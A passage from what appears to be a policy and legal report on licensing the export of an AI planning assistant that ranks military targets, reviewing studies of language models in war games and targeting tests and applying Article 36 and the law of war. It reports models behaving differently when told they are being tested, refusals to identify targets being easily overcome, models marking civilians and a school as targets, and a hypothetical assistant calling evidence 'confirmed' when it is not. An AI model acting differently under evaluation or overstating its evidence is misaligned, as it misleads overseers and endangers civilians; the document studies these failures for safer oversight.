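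The exact scores deserve some caution because the three language models that graded the plans, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the nine models under test. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the graders' legal judgements matched those of human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time. This agreement is high enough to show a large fall in quality, but not to separate two models with similar scores. For the example sale, people who know the recipient's files should do the grading.

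Li and colleagues also tested compression, which suppliers use to fit a model onto smaller computers. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cut one small model's compliance with IHL from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. They compressed only three small models, so compliance might fall much less in a large one. Still, a supplier that demonstrates the full model and then installs a compressed one has not tested the version the recipient will use.

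### The same question, asked again

Two analysts may ask the assistant the same question an hour apart and get different advice, without either of them finding out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Benjamin Jensen's team at CSIS conducted the study with Scale AI, a company that has supplied planning models to the US military. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the framing and asking every version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

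On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 percent of the questions, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Consistent answers are therefore not necessarily right.

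Suppliers can reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Jensen and colleagues set it fairly high. But a lower temperature does not stop a model from reacting to small changes in the question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gives an example from the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two answers to similar questions both recommended opening a direct line to the adversary, but only one also recommended sending more warships.

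The country named in the question also affects the model's advice. Jensen and colleagues found that, averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but it still means that a test with an American or unnamed user may not predict the advice the recipient will get. The supplier should therefore include the recipient's name, neighbours and doctrine in the test.

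Models can also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war in 32 scenarios. Half of the 12,800 questions began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, with a decrease in all 20 models.

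The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually direct, and a normal test might give the model only subtle clues. Even so, the supplier should make its test look like ordinary work, using the templates and accounts that the analysts will use, and should not tell the model what the test is for.

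### Civilians on the target list

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether models would choose to attack civilians. Each model controlled six invented countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

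| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance. The expected number of civilian casualties per civilian or dual-use strike also rose as the crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These casualty figures are rough because Drinkall based each on three historical attacks.

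Each simulation allowed at most 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's strikes on civilians made up only about 1.4 percent of that maximum. Yet most of its simulations included at least one such strike. Reporting only the percentage would therefore make the model look much safer than counting the simulations in which it attacked civilians.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and there were no human players for comparison. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence. A headquarters tool is unlikely to list "refugee camp" as an option. In the example sale, the assistant is more likely to fail by not recognising a civilian object at all.

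Results from Li and colleagues support this concern. The models they tested broke the law mainly by failing to detect that a legal rule applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 percent of the decisions where the law limited its choice, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75.6 percent. Three small models complied in only 31 to 38.5 percent and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Letting models reason before they answered raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which helps but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

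Newer models have replaced the best of these too. But an exporter should not dismiss a result only for its model's age, because a recipient that holds the weights may run the same version for years, and the models it can download and keep are often not the newest. The officer should look for results on the version in the contract.

In November 2026, Vals AI, a model evaluation company, tested more recent models on identifying targets in drone and satellite images (*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, 2026). Most of the drone images were artificial. About half of the commercial models identified targets immediately, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026), and Vals AI found the refusals easy to overcome. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets.

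One task used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stood beside a military complex. The United States bombed the school in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials. Anthropic replied that the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards.

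Vals AI did not specifically measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law or performance in real military work, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes. It was mainly concerned with misuse, especially by armed groups. An exporting state should read the results differently, because a model that refuses to identify targets would be useless for a lawful targeting task. But marking a school as a target is a serious error for any user. The trucks beside the clinic in the river case pose much the same problem, and the supplier should include many such pairs in its test.

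### Plans that escalate

Research on escalation began with a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated at first, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. These models are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly because later researchers reused its design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 later models, though newer versions have since replaced those too.

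Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a more elaborate game in which two models led rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

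Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or surrender, but no model chose any of them. At most, a losing model reduced its level of violence. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose very aggressive actions, and a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one turned them into all-out war.

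In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game, while in games with one it used them every time and won 75 percent. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the cause. The result is still useful to the officer because planning staff nearly always work to a deadline. A supplier that tests the assistant only on open-ended questions may find it more restrained than the commander will.

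Escalation may be easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version of the game ten times and scored every action, with higher scores for more violent actions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
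| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh the risk of provoking the adversary | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless settings can produce an alarming score, and a supplier should try adjusting the settings before giving up on a model. But the results come from one small, superseded model in one scenario. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their objectives, so a lower score could mean wiser plans or merely passive ones. Even if new settings lower the score, a recipient that controls the servers can change them back.

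### How much 300 clean trials prove

Once the supplier knows what to test, it has to decide how many trials to run. Suppose it tests the ranking function on 300 nominations and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. That is below 5 percent, so the supplier can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent.

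Under the rule of three, if a model makes no errors in testing, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 error-free trials, the limit is 1 percent. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, the supplier would need about 3,000. If the model makes one error, the supplier would need about 473 trials in total to support the 1 percent limit. The supplier should fix the number of trials in advance so that it can't keep testing until the figures look good.

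A tool can fail this test even if its true error rate is below 1 percent. At a true rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of 300 trials without an error is only about 22 percent. A supplier with a fairly good tool should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

Even an error rate of 1 percent can produce many errors if the recipient uses the tool heavily. Over 1,000 nominations, about 10 would be wrong, though the number would usually vary by chance between 4 and 17. The European general who wants 3,000 targets a day would get about 30 wrong nominations every day, any of which could be a farm lorry with a driver inside.

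The supplier must also explain what the 1 percent refers to. Suppose the assistant examines 20,000 trucks, of which 500 are military. If it finds all 500 but mistakes 1 percent of the 19,500 civilian trucks for military ones, it will nominate 195 civilian trucks. More than a quarter of the trucks on the target list would be civilian, although the supplier could truthfully advertise a 1 percent error rate per truck. The officer should ask for the error rate per nomination, which is the share of nominated trucks that are civilian.

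All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Ten questions about the same patrol report are not independent, because a model that misreads the report may get all ten wrong. Jensen and colleagues therefore treated each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis.

A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per report and r, from 0 to 1, is the correlation between errors on the same report. If the 300 trials are ten questions on each of 30 reports and r is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. If r is 1, they count as 30, and the limit is about 10 percent. It is better to use 300 different reports.

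### When the war differs from the test

However many trials the supplier runs, the results apply only to cases like those in the test. A test on clear daytime images and last year's reports gives almost no evidence of how well the assistant will handle night images, new enemy vehicles or a week when jamming cuts off half the sensors.

Suppose that the error rate is 0.5 percent in the daytime conditions tested but 10 percent at night, and that a fifth of the nominations come at night. Of 1,000 nominations, the 800 by day would include 4 errors and the 200 at night would include 20. The total of 24 is more than twice the 10 that the officer expected from a tool with a 1 percent error limit, even though the test was conducted honestly.

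Tests on the Minab images show that a clean result may not hold when the task is presented differently. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI ran 32 trials in each condition, and three OpenAI models never marked the school when it presented the task in the ordinary way. By the rule of three, this supports an error rate below about 9 percent. When Vals AI presented the task differently with the same images, the three models marked the school in 28 to 41 percent of trials.

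An enemy will look for conditions in which the assistant fails. The supplier should therefore report results separately for each condition, such as night, jamming and deliberate deception, and have a team try to fool the assistant. The officer can then limit approval to the conditions the supplier has tested.

### Testing the whole headquarters

Military users can object that war games and chat tests are poor evidence of how a model would behave in a working headquarters. In Payne's game, models play national leaders, whereas the assistant drafts plans for staff who can reject them. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions do not imitate real use, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model. Military users are right that nobody can use these experiments to predict how often the assistant would cause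 a wrongful strike.

But the missing context can make results worse as easily as better. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the whole system: the model, its data and interface, the people who use it, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that performs acceptably in a quiet test may fail when staff must process thousands of its outputs with only seconds for each. Simple tests are still useful for rejecting a model early. If it marks a school as a target when nothing is urgent, the officer has no reason to expect better during an attack.

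For the example sale, the supplier and the recipient could run an exercise with the 12 analysts, the target staff and the validation board, at the speed they expect in war. They would plant 50 wrong nominations among several hundred correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the board approves. Planting errors is faster than waiting for a fairly reliable model to make its own. If staff caught 40 of the 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 67 and 89 percent.

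Testers can combine the share of errors that staff catch with the model's error rate. If the assistant makes 10 wrong nominations in 1,000 and staff catch 80 percent of them, about 2 get through. If staff catch only 20 percent when the pace doubles, about 8 get through, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Experiments on people's reliance on machines suggest reasons for such a drop, but only an exercise with the recipient's staff can measure it.

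A second group should work through the same files without the assistant. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had human results for comparison, so their experiments cannot show whether models do worse than tired officers using spreadsheets. If the group without the assistant approves more attacks on farm lorries, the supplier has evidence that its tool could protect civilians.

The test must count errors as well as time saved. The Pentagon has reported that in an army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster checks are not necessarily better.

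Such an exercise takes weeks to prepare and occupies staff who have other work, so a supplier may offer the results for summarising and planning as evidence that the ranking function is safe too. The officer should not accept that evidence. Jensen and colleagues found that models which behaved alike on one kind of nuclear question often differed on another, and summarising a report and choosing which truck to attack have even less in common than those questions do. The targeting update needs its own trials and exercise, and the recipient's lawyers will need the results for their legal review.

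## Applying the law of war to the tool and to decisions made with it

Before the headquarters starts using the assistant, the recipient's lawyers may have to review it and decide whether its expected use would be lawful. They also have to advise on each particular attack when a commander considers a target that the assistant has ranked. Whether the assistant was reviewed, and whether it passed, does not by itself determine whether an attack made with its help is lawful.

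### What counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state.

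The treaty does not define its three categories, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) collects the meanings that states and lawyers have given them. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. States usually include the whole weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a missile together with its targeting sensor. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones, as opposed to the tactics of a single operation.

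The assistant is not a weapon. Buchan counts Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. In the river case, people interrupt the chain several times. It is harder to say whether the assistant is a means or method of warfare.

### The dispute over decision-support tools

Buchan applies a test that other lawyers proposed for surveillance systems, under which a system is a means of warfare if it collects and processes information that the force uses for targeting. By this test, Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which marks buildings, are both means of warfare, even though officers make the final decisions. Buchan also cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who concludes that such tools are at least methods of warfare, a label that leads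 to the same duty.

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC says states must review a decision-support tool if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. It adds that states should consider reviewing every AI tool involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. This weaker wording suggests that even the ICRC is not sure the legal duty covers all such tools.

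Opponents of this broad reading can argue that lawyers in the past often treated "means" as another word for weapons, and that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the components that directly injure people or damage property, and software that ranks trucks does neither.

A broad reading also has no obvious limit, because almost everything in a headquarters contributes to targeting in some way. Buchan excludes tools that map terrain, but the staff may learn from a map that a clinic stands beside the trucks.

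In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja suggest a way around the problem. They warn against an overly legalistic debate about categories and recommend looking at what each function does. If international law regulates the function, the state should check that its forces can use it lawfully. The assistant's ranking function needs a review because the law regulates the choice of targets in detail. The law rarely bears on a fuel schedule. The original version falls between these cases, and because its summaries may end up in target files, the recipient would be wise to review it on first delivery.

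Many recipients will have little experience of reviewing new weapons. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so, which means most parties to the Protocol probably ignore Article 36. The licensing officer should therefore ask who will conduct the review and what they have reviewed before.

A favourable review is also only limited evidence that a tool is safe. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could have met Article 36's formal criteria, because the main problem was how Israeli forces used them, including the speed and the number of targets. Reviewers assess an item's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. When they review the assistant, they should consider the expected pace of use, since a ranking function that is acceptable for ten nominations a day may not be for a thousand.

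The campaigners Guyot and Moyes (2026) go much further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calling on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new international rules exist. That would rule out the ranking function, but probably not a feature that only searches target files for nearby clinics.

### The buyer's own review

After a sale, the recipient must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the supplier's opinion or another state's review. Britain, for example, reviews equipment that another country's forces already use. Buchan's reasons for this rule are that sellers may make impressive claims that prove false in practice, and that a buyer may combine the product with other equipment in ways the seller never considered. A product can also be "new" to a buyer after years of use elsewhere. A Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog says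 that Belgium's reviews cover every weapon not yet in its arsenal.

The recipient should start its legal review early. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano say that a state buying a system should review it while considering the offer. A lawyer who first sees the assistant after the recipient has paid for it will find it much harder to object.

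The exporting state may need to conduct a legal review in addition to making its licensing decision. Buchan argues that a government "studies" an item under Article 36 when it examines it to meet its own legal obligations, which could include deciding on an export licence. On this view, the licensing officer should consult a government lawyer about the ranking function, but the exporting state's review would not replace the recipient's.

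Reviewers need not be engineers, but they must understand the training and the test results. Goussac and Liivoja note that industry often holds the most performance data, and that contracts and trade secrets can keep those data from the state. There may also be too little data to share. In a briefing for the June 2026 UN talks in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone is testing it.

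According to Buchan, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to impose strict conditions or reject it. Nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer, so approval with conditions is probably the best result the supplier can expect.

Buchan illustrates such conditions with an armed robotic vehicle. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the safe conditions. A checklist for the assistant might allow rankings based on daytime images but not night images, and require staff to open the original image whenever a target is near a clinic.

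The review must cover more than IHL. If the assistant summarises intercepted calls from a crowded city, the lawyers have to consider whether the right to privacy applies there and how far the recipient may restrict it. A recipient that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights may also have to satisfy the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance. A military lawyer who specialises in targeting may need help with these questions.

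### Reviewing updates

Lawyers agree that some updates need a new review, but disagree about which ones. Buchan would require one after a "material change". For example, a force that modifies its network defence software so that the software can also attack enemy networks would have to review it again. A drone that is made lighter and uses less fuel, but works in the same way, would not need a new review. The Australian Department of Defence similarly requires lawyers to review a "materially modified" item before it enters service. The ICRC wants states to update the review whenever they use a tool in a new way or modify it in a way that changes its function or effects.

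| Change to the assistant | Buchan's test | The ICRC's test |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds the ranking function | New review | New review |
| New model weights, same functions | New review if the change is material | New review if the effects change |
| Analysts start pasting in lists of trucks to rank | Arguably a new method, though the software is the same | New review |
| A new colour scheme | No review | No review |

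New weights are the difficult case because they can change which trucks the assistant ranks first, and nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing it. The recipient should therefore rerun the earlier trials before deciding whether to repeat the whole review.

Assaad and Dorsey suggest continuous or repeated reviews instead, but Buchan rejects the idea that every AI system needs continuous review. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, written for autonomous weapons, proposes a compromise in which a full review before use is followed by monitoring of the system's legality during the conflict. That would suit the assistant, since the war can change between updates.

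Legal reviews also have to keep up with updates to the model. Germany reviews cyber tools while it plans operations, and Vestner and Borgesano think this could work for AI. It would let lawyers review an update in days. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge or be able to reach the right experts. A central team could review the model, and the field lawyer would then check that each operation stays within the conditions that team sets.

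The recipient also needs a new review if its legal obligations change. For example, governments agreed in November 2026 to develop rules on autonomous weapons. If those rules become binding and cover software connected to such weapons, the recipient would have to review the ranking function again.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I. According to Buchan, they are the only non-parties known to review new weapons. Pentagon policy requires reviews, but the US government has said it does not regard Article 36, the protocol's review requirement, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not say that customary law requires them.

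Assaad and Dorsey consider the duty to review new weapons arguably part of customary law. Buchan sees two obstacles to that view: few parties to Additional Protocol I seem to comply with Article 36, which contains the duty, and the two non-parties that conduct reviews do not accept that customary law requires them. This makes the argument for a customary duty fairly weak.

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions better supports a narrower duty to review weapons. Buchan argues that a state cannot ensure that its own forces respect IHL unless it checks new weapons, means and methods before using them. The ICRC also derives a duty to review from this article. Buchan's version requires a check only before use and only against IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers all the international law that binds the state.

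A recipient still needs a legal review even if the American supplier says the Pentagon already uses the same software. The Pentagon may never have reviewed it, since American policy requires reviews only for weapons and weapon systems. An exporting state can also ask for a review from a recipient that is not party to the Protocol, whether or not customary law requires one.

### Identifying and verifying a target

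Once the headquarters is using the assistant, its commanders must apply the rules on attack to each target. The ICRC holds that people must make these legal determinations and remain accountable for them. They may use software to inform their judgement, but not to replace it.

Under the rule of distinction, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The assistant can help by matching a truck to known bridging vehicles or listing every report that mentions it. The commander then has to judge whether the truck currently meets both conditions.

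This is easiest for objects that are military by nature, such as a purpose-built bridging vehicle, and harder for civilian objects that become targets through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a taxi that soldiers requisition to reach the front. The taxi contributes to military action only while they are using it. A farm lorry carrying bridge sections is similar. If the assistant uses yesterday's report of the load, it may still rank the lorry highly after the driver has gone back to moving hay.

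Some objects become military objectives because of what the enemy intends to do with them. The ICRC considers AI poorly suited to inferring intentions and expects AI predictions of enemy behaviour to be unreliable. A language model will readily write that the enemy "plans to use the mill as a bridge depot", but the commander should treat this as a guess unless a report supports it.

When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a normally civilian object such as a house or school is not contributing to military action. The treaty does not express doubt as a percentage. If a vision model gives a truck a score of 0.81 for being military, the actual chance may be lower than 81 percent, because many models give scores that are too high. The commander needs to know how often the model is right about trucks with that score, and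 what else the image could show.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and has no special protection. The assistant can do much of the preparation by setting out the conflicting reports side by side, showing how old each one is and suggesting which drone could take another look. But the ICRC says that users must assess information from all sources reasonably available, and that relying on one tool's output is unlikely to be enough, especially for planned attacks, when there is more time. A summary and a ranking from the same assistant do not count as two sources, so the staff must open the reports themselves.

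Verification cannot correct an unlawful targeting policy. If the recipient's guidance treats every adult man near a bridge as a fighter, the assistant may apply it consistently. The ICRC warns that AI tools used within such policies will only reproduce the harm, faster and on a larger scale.

### Proportionality and the use of numbers

In a proportionality assessment, software is most useful for estimating civilian harm. The ICRC accepts a computer's casualty estimate as one source of information for the commander. But the commander must also judge the concrete and direct military advantage, and then decide whether the harm would be excessive in relation to it. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so nobody can say how many hours of delay to an enemy division are worth one civilian life. The ICRC says that the judgements IHL requires generally cannot be reduced to formulas or numerical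 values.

People who favour numerical estimates can reply that they do not need a formula for the whole decision. A written estimate forces staff to state their assumptions and lets them compare two weapons or two times of day. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, adds that modelling can bring indirect harm into the decision. Her example is an electrical substation that supplies both military facilities and a city. Without a model, a commander might know only that the power would fail for some time. A model lets staff estimate how long it would be out, which districts would be affected and what would happen to water pumps and hospitals, and the commander then has to weigh that harm too.

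Geairon also warns that a model's estimates can leave out harm. Data from a war zone often omit the informal roads that people use to reach aid, or the families sheltering in a school. An estimate of 2.4 casualties looks exact, but it may include none of these people. Long-term harm, such as the loss of a school year, is even harder to count and so easier to overlook.

Each argument is right about part of the decision. Numbers are useful for describing expected harm, as long as staff also see the assumptions and the worst plausible case. They become dangerous when staff treat them as the legal answer. Some forces require a more senior officer to approve any strike above a set number of expected civilian deaths. That is a sensible way to assign approval, but it does not make strikes below the number lawful. Two expected civilian deaths might be excessive in a strike on an empty truck but acceptable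 in a strike on the last bridge that could carry an attacking division across a river.

A language model can write a plausible casualty figure without calculating anything. It should therefore give only figures copied from dedicated software, together with their assumptions, and staff should reject any figure they cannot trace to its source.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

The commander's duties continue after approval. Those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The assistant could be valuable here because it can compare each new report with the list of approved targets all night, when human staff would tire. If a patrol reports a bus beside one of the trucks, the assistant can send an alert at once.

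An alert protects people only if someone reads it, understands it and can reach the crew in time. The recipient therefore has to give a named officer on each shift the authority to suspend a strike. It should also expect the assistant to miss some changes, such as one that a villager reported but nobody entered into the system. The absence of an alert means only that the assistant found no conflict in the reports it received.

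### The reasonable commander and better tools

Commanders make these decisions with incomplete information, and the law takes this into account. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander standard. It protects a commander whose careful decision turned out badly, but not one who ignored an available report. The assistant ranking a target first is not a sufficient reason to attack it.

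How far a reasonable commander may trust the assistant depends on what the force knows about it. If tests showed that one in ten of its night-time nominations was wrong, a commander who approves one without a further check is taking a known risk. The supplier's test results therefore affect both the legal review and the legality of later decisions, so commanders need to see them.

Commanders with better tools may also have to do more. States generally understand "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, considering military and humanitarian needs. Without the assistant, checking a target against 40,000 old reports could take weeks, so no one would expect it of a commander with an hour to decide. If the assistant can search them in a minute, the check becomes feasible. Geairon argues that AI creates no new legal obligations but raises the level of diligence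 that existing ones require. This seems right, because the duty has always depended on what the attacker could do.

One could object that this penalises careful forces, since an army with a better tool must meet a higher standard than one without it. Some armies might avoid a tool that finds clinics so that nobody could blame them for missing one. The objection has some force, because IHL does not clearly oblige every state to buy the best available technology. But parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, and the ICRC wants them to develop tools specifically for that purpose. Refusing an affordable tool in order to know less would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

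More information can also make a decision worse. If the assistant returns 300 pages one hour before a strike, the commander has the one line that mentions a clinic but may never see it. A fair judgement of what was feasible has to consider how the tool presented its results and how long the staff had to read them.

### Detention and evacuation

The five grades in the example sale measure how close an output is to a strike. They are a poor measure of the effects on people whom the recipient detains or moves. The assistant's summaries could affect these people from the first day. For example, the assistant might write that a baker "is linked to the engineer unit" because his phone was often near its camp, when he was only delivering bread.

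Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern a civilian only for imperative reasons of security. The internee has a right of appeal, and if the internment continues, the authorities must review it periodically, if possible every six months. A language model can assemble the file and list the evidence on both sides. It should not decide whether the civilian is dangerous, and the officials who hear the appeal need the underlying evidence, such as phone records, as well as the summary. The ICRC says that only human authorities can properly decide whether and for how long to detain someone, considering matters such as age and health. It also wants them to keep direct contact with detainees, because guards and officials who talk to detainees notice illness or a mistaken identity that a file may not show.

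Evacuation has received less attention. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to evacuate an area if the population's safety or imperative military reasons require it, and people must be able to return home as soon as the fighting there ends. The assistant could help by estimating how many buses a village needs or translating instructions into the local language. But if it translates "north road" as "south road", or recommends a route over a bridge the recipient plans to destroy, it could send families into danger. Someone who speaks the language and knows the current plan should check every message before it goes out.

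Civilians who stay after an evacuation order remain civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Some will be too old or ill to leave, and others will not have received the message. If the assistant calculates civilian harm as though the village were empty, its estimate for a later strike will be too low.

Governments have barely begun to consider such uses. In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba (2026) observe that international discussions have concentrated on military applications, and urge government lawyers to develop views on humanitarian ones. The recipient should not assume that a legal review of the ranking function also covers detention or evacuation. Each use needs its own tests and its own person responsible for decisions.

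### One nomination in the example sale

In the river case, suppose the updated assistant now ranks the trucks beside the clinic as the top target and describes them as "four bridging vehicles, confirmed by three sources". The target file contains the following evidence.

| Source | Age | What it indicates | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | 9 hours | Four long vehicles under netting, labelled as bridging vehicles | Timber lorries look similar |
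| Intercepted message | 14 hours | Engineers discuss "the long loads" | They may mean the other village |
| Patrol report | 2 days | Soldiers saw two bridge sections near the clinic | The sections may have moved |
| Clinic register | 6 months | A clinic with 20 beds | It does not show who is there now |

None of these sources confirms four bridging vehicles. The assistant combined three partial indications and wrote "confirmed". A target officer who opens the sources can correct the error in a few minutes, but a board that reads only the ranking would probably not notice it.

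The casualty estimate has a similar weakness. The recipient's casualty software predicts 1 civilian casualty if the clinic is almost empty, 4 if it is in normal use and 40 if displaced families are sheltering there. Staff estimate the chances of these situations at 70, 25 and 5 percent. The average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 40, or 3.7 casualties. The file gives only 1.8 because the calculation left out the displaced families, who do not appear in the old register. More than half of the expected harm comes from a situation with a 5 percent chance, so the commander should see all three figures as well as the average.

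The commander then asks what else the staff could feasibly do to verify the target. A drone can reach the village within an hour, and the enemy division cannot cross before the following night. The commander loses almost nothing by waiting for the drone, so the duty to verify requires it. The new images show three bridging vehicles, one timber lorry and about 60 people outside the clinic with bedding and cooking pots.

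The three bridging vehicles are military objectives, but the timber lorry is not. The clinic has special protection, and the people outside it appear to be civilians. The expected harm is now close to 40 casualties, not 3.7. The military advantage depends on the width of the river, which the ranking left out. The river is so wide that the division needs the equipment from both villages to cross it, so destroying the equipment in the other village would stop the crossing just as well. When an attacker can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to choose the one where a strike is expected to endanger civilians least. The commander refuses the nomination and approves a strike on the trucks in the other village, which stand in an empty field.

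While the aircraft is on its way, a patrol reports that children have walked into the field. The assistant sends an alert, and the duty officer suspends the attack until they have left.

If the equipment beside the clinic alone had been enough for a crossing, the decision would have been much harder. One reasonable commander might have waited for the trucks to leave the village, and another might have looked for a way to block the approach road. But no reasonable commander could have approved the strike based on the original file when a drone was an hour away and there was a full day to spare.

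## Giving staff enough time and knowledge to control the decision

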